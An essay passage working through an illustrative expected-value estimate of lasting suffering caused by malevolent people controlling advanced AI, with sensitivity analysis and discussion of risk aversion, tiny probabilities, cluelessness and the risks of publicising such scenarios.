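The following calculation covers every step from the kind of world to the amount of suffering. Its inputs are illustrative rather than published forecasts, though they are broadly compatible with the evidence on each factor. Intensity is 1 throughout, which assumes that rulers who want suffering choose the worst kind they can produce.

Suppose the chance of a one-power world is 26%, which is what remains if the 74% forecast for a many-power world that Althaus and colleagues cite from Metaculus is right. In 30% of one-power worlds a person or small group is in control. A fifth of these controllers are malevolent or fanatical, a tenth of the harmful ones create lasting suffering, and those who do so spend an average of 1% of all resources on it:

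0.26 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.56 × 10⁻⁵ of a full-scale unit

(10⁻⁵ is one hundred-thousandth.) In a many-power world several rulers hold separate shares, so a single number, the share of all resources that harmful controllers hold, replaces the second and third factors. If that share is 2% and harmful rulers behave as before, the result is

0.74 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.48 × 10⁻⁵

The total is about 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ of a full-scale unit. If 20 billion galaxies are reachable, that is as much suffering as devoting roughly 600,000 of them to producing it.

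The two worlds contribute almost equally to the estimate, although the many-power world is nearly three times as likely. In the one-power world, harmful controllers hold an expected 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of resources, three times the 2% in the many-power world. The 2% would follow if, for example, small groups ruled a tenth of all resources and a fifth of those groups were harmful. The calculation therefore assumes that small groups gain control less often in the many-power world. If they gained it just as often, both shares would be 6% and the number of powers would not affect the estimate.

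In the one-power world, the chance of any lasting deliberate suffering is 0.26 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1, or about 1 in 640. Most likely there would be none, but if there were some, the amount could be thousands of times larger than the expected value of 3.0 × 10⁻⁵. The small expected value therefore doesn't mean that a small amount of suffering will occur.

### Changing one input at a time

If the chance of a one-power world is 60% instead of 26%, the total rises to 4.4 × 10⁻⁵. If harmful controllers hold only 0.5% of resources in the many-power world, that world's contribution falls to 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ and the total to 1.9 × 10⁻⁵. Neither change would matter much when choosing between problems that differ by a factor of a thousand. The table varies each input over a wide range and keeps the others at their starting values.

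| Input | Starting value | Range | Total, in full-scale units | Highest total ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a one-power world | 26% | 17% to 74% | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 |
| Chance that a small group controls it | 30% | 10% to 60% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 |
| Chance that this group is harmful | 20% | 5% to 50% | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 |
| Share held by harmful controllers in a many-power world | 2% | 0.5% to 6% | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 |
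| Chance that a harmful controller creates lasting suffering | 10% | 5% to 50% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 10 |
| Share of resources spent on it | 1% | one in a million to 50% | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 500,000 |

The share of resources spent on suffering affects the total far more than the other five inputs combined. Moving it from its lowest to its highest value multiplies the total by half a million, while doing the same with the other five together multiplies it by about 475.

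That result depends on the ranges as well as the formula. If someone found a good general reason why no ruler would devote more than a thousandth of his resources to cruelty, the total could not exceed 3 × 10⁻⁶ with the other inputs unchanged, and the last row's ratio would fall to 1,000. This input would still matter most, but by a much smaller margin.

Changing one input at a time can also hide links between inputs. The chance that a controller is harmful is used directly in the one-power calculation and helps determine the 2% in the other calculation. Lowering that chance from 20% to 5% in both calculations cuts the total to a quarter, or 7.6 × 10⁻⁶. The table shows a much smaller fall because it lowers the chance in only one calculation.

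### War, sabotage and indifference

The model leaves out war and threats. Martin ranks war as the biggest danger from the misuse of transformative AI, because people have often used new technology destructively in war and some destabilising AI weapons look feasible soon. In the war imagined earlier, a tenth of all resources produced suffering at half the maximum intensity. In the many-power world, harmful leaders would double the expected suffering if they added 1 in 1,200 to the chance of that war.

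The estimate also omits sabotage. If an attacker had a 1 in 33,000 chance of reversing the goals of an AI that was about to fill the universe with happy lives, that risk alone would match the total.

Some routes to lasting cruelty might not involve a controller. In Martin's "Hell on Earth" scenario, AI makes radicalisation extremely effective, and ideologies that glorify suffering spread better than their rivals. Human values change permanently, although nobody has seized power. In the 2019 survey behind Martin's scores, the median respondent put 20% on catastrophes outside the five listed kinds, which suggests any list of routes is likely to be incomplete.

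Including these routes can only raise the total. However, 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ is not the value of preventing malevolent control, because that value excludes suffering that would have happened anyway.

Indifference is one source of suffering that might happen anyway. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it causes lasting suffering on a large scale, using 1% of resources at an intensity of 0.01. The expected amount is

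0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵

This is a third of the deliberate total. At an intensity of 0.1, the total from indifference rises to 10⁻⁴, more than three times the deliberate total. The two are equal at an intensity of about 0.03. But if cruel rulers spend a millionth of their resources on suffering instead of a hundredth, indifference causes over 3,000 times as much expected suffering as they do, even at the lowest of these intensities. The comparison therefore depends on how much cruel rulers would spend and how badly the victims of indifference would suffer, which are two of the least certain quantities in the estimate.

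### Ranges instead of single numbers

Multiplying a single estimate for each factor can hide how likely extreme results are. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) studied this problem in estimates of the number of alien civilisations. These usually come from the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the fraction of planets with life. Their simplified example multiplies nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Using the middle value of 0.1 for every factor gives each star a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a civilisation. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, with almost no chance of having none.

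When Sandberg and colleagues drew each factor at random from its range, about 21% of the simulated galaxies were empty, a possibility that the estimate from single numbers didn't show. The average chance per star was still one in a billion, because the average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages.

They also made new estimates by randomly picking a published value for each factor and multiplying the values together. The results had a mean of 53 million civilisations in the galaxy and a median (the middle value) of 100. A few enormous products raised the mean without changing the median.

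An estimate of malevolent control can behave in the same way. Suppose it multiplies five independent factors, each of which has a 90% chance of lying between a tenth of its median and ten times its median. Suppose too that each factor is *lognormal*, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The standard deviation of that logarithm is

σ = ln 10 / 1.645 ≈ 1.40

The mean of a lognormal quantity is its median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), which is about 2.66 here. For the product of all five factors, the ratio of mean to median is the fifth power of this number, or about 134.

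This is because values ten times too low and ten times too high don't cancel out in an average. If a factor is equally likely to be 0.1 or 10, its average is 5.05 rather than 1. With two such factors, the four possible products are 0.01, 1, 1 and 100, and their average is about 25.5. Each further factor makes the largest products larger, while the smallest can only get closer to zero. In the example with five lognormal factors, the highest 1% of outcomes contribute almost four fifths of the mean.

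The factor of 134 is too high for the worked estimate, however, because probabilities and shares of resources cannot exceed one, and ten times 0.26 is 2.6. If we treat the five one-power inputs as medians, give them these ranges and set any value above one to one, the mean is only about 20 times the product of the medians. Most of the reduction comes from the largest inputs, which have much less room to rise than a share of 1%.

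Correlation between the factors can raise or lower the result. If the logarithms of the five factors have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, the uncapped mean is about 6,800 times the median. If the correlation is −0.1, the mean is only about 19 times the median. A positive correlation is plausible because a violent struggle might bring a crueller ruler to power and also destroy the institutions that could restrain him. A negative one is also plausible, since technology that makes coups easy and bloodless would make a takeover more likely but might attract less harmful plotters.

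Safeguards can also fail together. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, discusses a model with several layers of protection against an AI catastrophe. Grossi argues that for someone with no idea how strong each layer is, relationships between the layers make disaster more likely than it first appears.

This correction applies only to medians or "typical" values. If the 1% share of resources is already an average that includes the rare rulers who would spend half, multiplying 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ by 134, or even by 20, would count those rulers twice. Many people who give a best guess don't say whether they mean an average or a typical value, and this can affect their estimate more than anything else in it.

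### A mean that depends on rare extremes

One objection is that the mean is the wrong number to use, because it describes a world that almost nobody expects. Froolow's *Dissolving AI Risk* applied Sandberg and colleagues' method to forecasts of a catastrophe from AI that escapes human control. About a third of the simulated worlds had a risk below 1%, and about 8% had a risk above 35%. The arithmetic mean was 9.65%, but the essay's headline figure was 1.6%, from a geometric mean of the odds, which gives very high and very low odds equal weight.

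A commenter replied that decisions should be based on the arithmetic mean. Suppose your chance of winning a bet is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, and you gain $80 if you win and lose $20 if you don't. The arithmetic mean is 25%, so you gain $5 on average by accepting. If you used the geometric mean of the odds instead, you would put your chance at about 9% and refuse a favourable bet. The commenter thought that a geometric mean could be reasonable for combining several experts' opinions on one factor, but that a decision should rest on the arithmetic mean over the remaining uncertainty.

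Froolow's main point was that any average discards useful information. The average is the same whether 2% of cruel rulers spend half of all resources or all of them spend 1%, but the first case calls for keeping a few extreme people out of power, while the second calls for restraints on nearly every ruler who might be cruel.

The commenter agreed that the range of possibilities can matter, but only if one divides them according to what an action can change. For example, one could describe a 10% overall chance of drawing a dangerous ball from an urn as an even chance of an urn with a 19% risk or one with a 1% risk. One could also describe it as a 10% chance of an urn with a 99.1% risk and a 90% chance of one with a 0.1% risk. In the second case, someone who can only make the final draw safer can do little, because nearly every ball in the riskier urn is dangerous, but someone who can influence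 the choice of urn can do a great deal. Screening candidates for powerful positions is like influencing the choice of urn, because it affects who rules without changing what any given ruler wants.

Using the mean is therefore defensible, but it makes the estimate sensitive to claims about people unlike anyone who has ever ruled. Anyone who uses the mean should say how much of the total comes from the most extreme cases.

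### Risk aversion

Expected value treats a certain loss of 1 and a 1% chance of losing 100 as equally bad, but many people would rather avoid the gamble. *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (Pettigrew, 2022) uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that allows for this preference by giving worse outcomes more weight than their probability.

In the theory, a function R adjusts the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome. With R(p) = p^1.5, which represents moderate risk aversion, a one-in-a-million chance of the best outcome counts as one in a billion, a thousandfold reduction. The worst outcome gets a weight of 1 − R(1 − p), which for small p is about 1.5p, an increase of only half. Applied to suffering alone, this could raise the worked total from 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ to at most 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, a trivial change compared with the uncertainty about how much a ruler would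 spend.

Risk aversion matters more when one weighs suffering against happiness. Pettigrew supposes that a long happy future has a probability of one in a million, and that an equally long miserable one, in which a small oligarchy might enslave everyone else, has a probability of one in a billion. Preventing extinction makes both more likely. With any exponent above 1.5, bringing about a painless end to humanity is then better, under the theory, than working for a long happy future. For comparison, a birdwatcher with an exponent of 1.5 would value an even chance of seeing 100 new species or none about as much as a guaranteed 35.

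Many people would take this conclusion as proof that the method is flawed. In a later version of the paper, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew remains agnostic about what to conclude. Work against malevolent control doesn't raise the same dilemma, since it can make a miserable future less likely without making a happy one less likely. A risk-averse person has somewhat more reason to support this work than a risk-neutral one.

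### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Another objection is that a small enough chance should not govern our decisions, however terrible the outcome. Otherwise anyone could get our money by describing a terrible enough outcome, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging.

The probabilities in the worked estimate are not that small. The chance of lasting deliberate suffering in a one-power world is 1 in 640. If 2% of the rulers who cause it would spend half of all resources on it, the chance of that extreme case is about 1 in 32,000. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* suggests one in a million as a very cautious threshold, because people routinely guard against risks around that size without being thought foolish. Pilots train for engine failures that they will probably never experience and that cause fatal crashes on fewer than one flight in a million. Astronomers look for asteroids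 large enough to destroy civilisation, although the chance of an impact is between one in a million and one in ten million per century.

The chance that one donor prevents the extreme case is much smaller. A project that removed a ten-thousandth of the 1-in-32,000 risk would have about a 1 in 320 million chance of doing so. But ignoring such small chances can mean ignoring a large total risk, because one can divide almost any risk into pieces that small. The essay's estimate for crossing a road without looking is roughly eight serious injuries per million crossings. Someone who ignored every chance below 1 in 100,000 would never look, and after 80 years of daily crossings would have had about a one-in-five chance of serious injury.

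Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every general rule for weighing tiny probabilities of enormous values has implications that are hard to accept. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for a slightly lower chance of 100 years, and so on. Each trade looks sensible, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living another day.

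Any theory about such trades has one of three unattractive results. A reckless theory ranks a minute chance of something vast above any certain good. A timid theory sometimes ranks an enormous improvement as not worth a tiny extra risk. The third kind allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. The same problem arises for harm, where a timid person might refuse to exchange a 1% chance of an astronomically long torment for a 1.001% chance of a far shorter one. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity especially implausible here, because additional years of suffering don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate.

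Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) argues for a view close to recklessness on the grounds that the alternatives are worse. Some philosophers and mathematicians have proposed ignoring sufficiently small probabilities, and many economists put an upper limit on how much any outcome can matter. These alternatives can make today's best choice depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, even though we can't affect their lives. Wilkinson also distrusts our intuitions about small chances. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance.

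*On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) states the version that applies to harm: for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some greater disaster is even worse. The full-scale unit limits this somewhat, because no disaster can exceed 1, but the limit is very high. A 1 in 10²⁰ chance of a full-scale disaster has 20 times the expected suffering of a hell that is certain to happen and uses an entire solar system. Someone who finds that comparison absurd could still take the 1-in-32,000 chance seriously.

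The evidence behind a probability may matter more than its size. A commenter on *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* argued that a one-in-a-trillion chance based on good astronomical data deserves action, while a made-up figure should be heavily discounted because it could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. By that standard, the weakest number in the worked estimate is the share of resources a ruler would spend, even though 1% doesn't look tiny. The essay's reply was to state the discount as a number, apply it, and then treat the reduced estimate like any other.

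### Probabilities that nobody knows

Economists and philosophers often distinguish risk, where the odds are known, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where they are not. Grossi applies this distinction to estimates of AI catastrophe. The character of the first person to control superhuman AI is an uncertainty.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not act on such estimates, because a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Banning the release of open AI models, for example, would harm many companies and users to prevent a speculative danger. But the essay accepts that forecasts may be useful to researchers, companies and other private decision-makers. A charity can therefore use the worked estimate to choose research projects, but a government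 needs better evidence to forbid something. Many safeguards against coups, such as independent tests for hidden loyalties, can also be justified on ordinary grounds, without any estimate of cosmic suffering.

Some philosophers replace uncertain probabilities with ranges. On a strict version of this approach, one action is better than another only if its expected outcome is better for every probability in the range. Suppose a safeguard would prevent 10⁻⁶ units of deliberate suffering, but might also cause between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵ units by helping a careless government stay in power. The safeguard reduces total suffering at the low end of that range and increases it at the high end, so under the strict rule neither adopting it nor rejecting it is better.

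DiGiovanni (2026) goes much further in *Cluelessness*. Many possible consequences of our actions have never occurred to us, so even the range of their effects is unclear. DiGiovanni concludes that if we care impartially about all consequences, we have no justification for preferring any action to any other. Our other values and moral rules would still give us reasons to act, so a person could oppose torture and dictatorship without knowing how that would affect the next billion years.

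*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* gives one possible reply, that actions can be more or less justified even when none is best across the whole range of probabilities. Because there is no sharp line between plausible and implausible probabilities, an action that does badly only near the edge of the range is more justified than one that does badly across most of it. This reply seems to work for safeguards that directly prevent a cruel person from taking power. It helps less with research that makes all AI more obedient, because harm from a malevolent user is an obvious effect of that research rather than a remote possibility.

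### The danger of publicising the scenarios

Describing how a cruel ruler might use AI could inspire someone to do it. Pettigrew warns that when safety researchers imagine the most devastating uses of a technology, they may create "blueprints for bad actors". Publicity could also attract people who enjoy shocking others, or encourage leaders to threaten atrocities that their opponents have come to fear.

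Secrecy also does harm, since companies and governments are unlikely to guard against a danger they have never considered. Suppose publishing an estimate leads to safeguards that reduce expected suffering by 1%, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of inspiring someone who doubles it. The expected benefit is then ten times the expected harm, but if the chance of inspiring someone is 1 in 50, the expected harm is twice the expected benefit.

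Nobody knows the real figures, but an author can reduce the danger of publishing an estimate without losing much. The calculation needs only the share of resources and the intensity of the suffering, so the author can leave out methods of torture, plans for stealing an AI system and advice on making threats believable. General warnings about cruel dictators are already common, so another one probably adds little danger. Detailed new methods could add more, and anyone who devises one should discuss it privately with people who can build defences.

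### Checking someone else's estimate

These checks will find most of the serious problems in an estimate of this kind:

- Find the deadline for gaining control, the date when the count of suffering stops and the unit. A probability of "existential catastrophe" may include painless extinction.
- See whether each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened, and whether limits such as lock-in enter only once.
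- Find out whether the inputs are means or medians. If they are ranges, look for impossible values above one and for factors that should move together.
- Divide the share of resources by 1,000, then recalculate. A conclusion that survives this is much more trustworthy.
- Remove the most extreme 1% of cases and see how much of the total remains.
- List the missing routes, especially war, threats and sabotage.
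- If the author recommends a safeguard, subtract the suffering that would happen anyway, including suffering from indifference.
- Distrust extra digits. The "1.56" in the worked estimate helps readers follow the arithmetic, but even the power of ten is uncertain.
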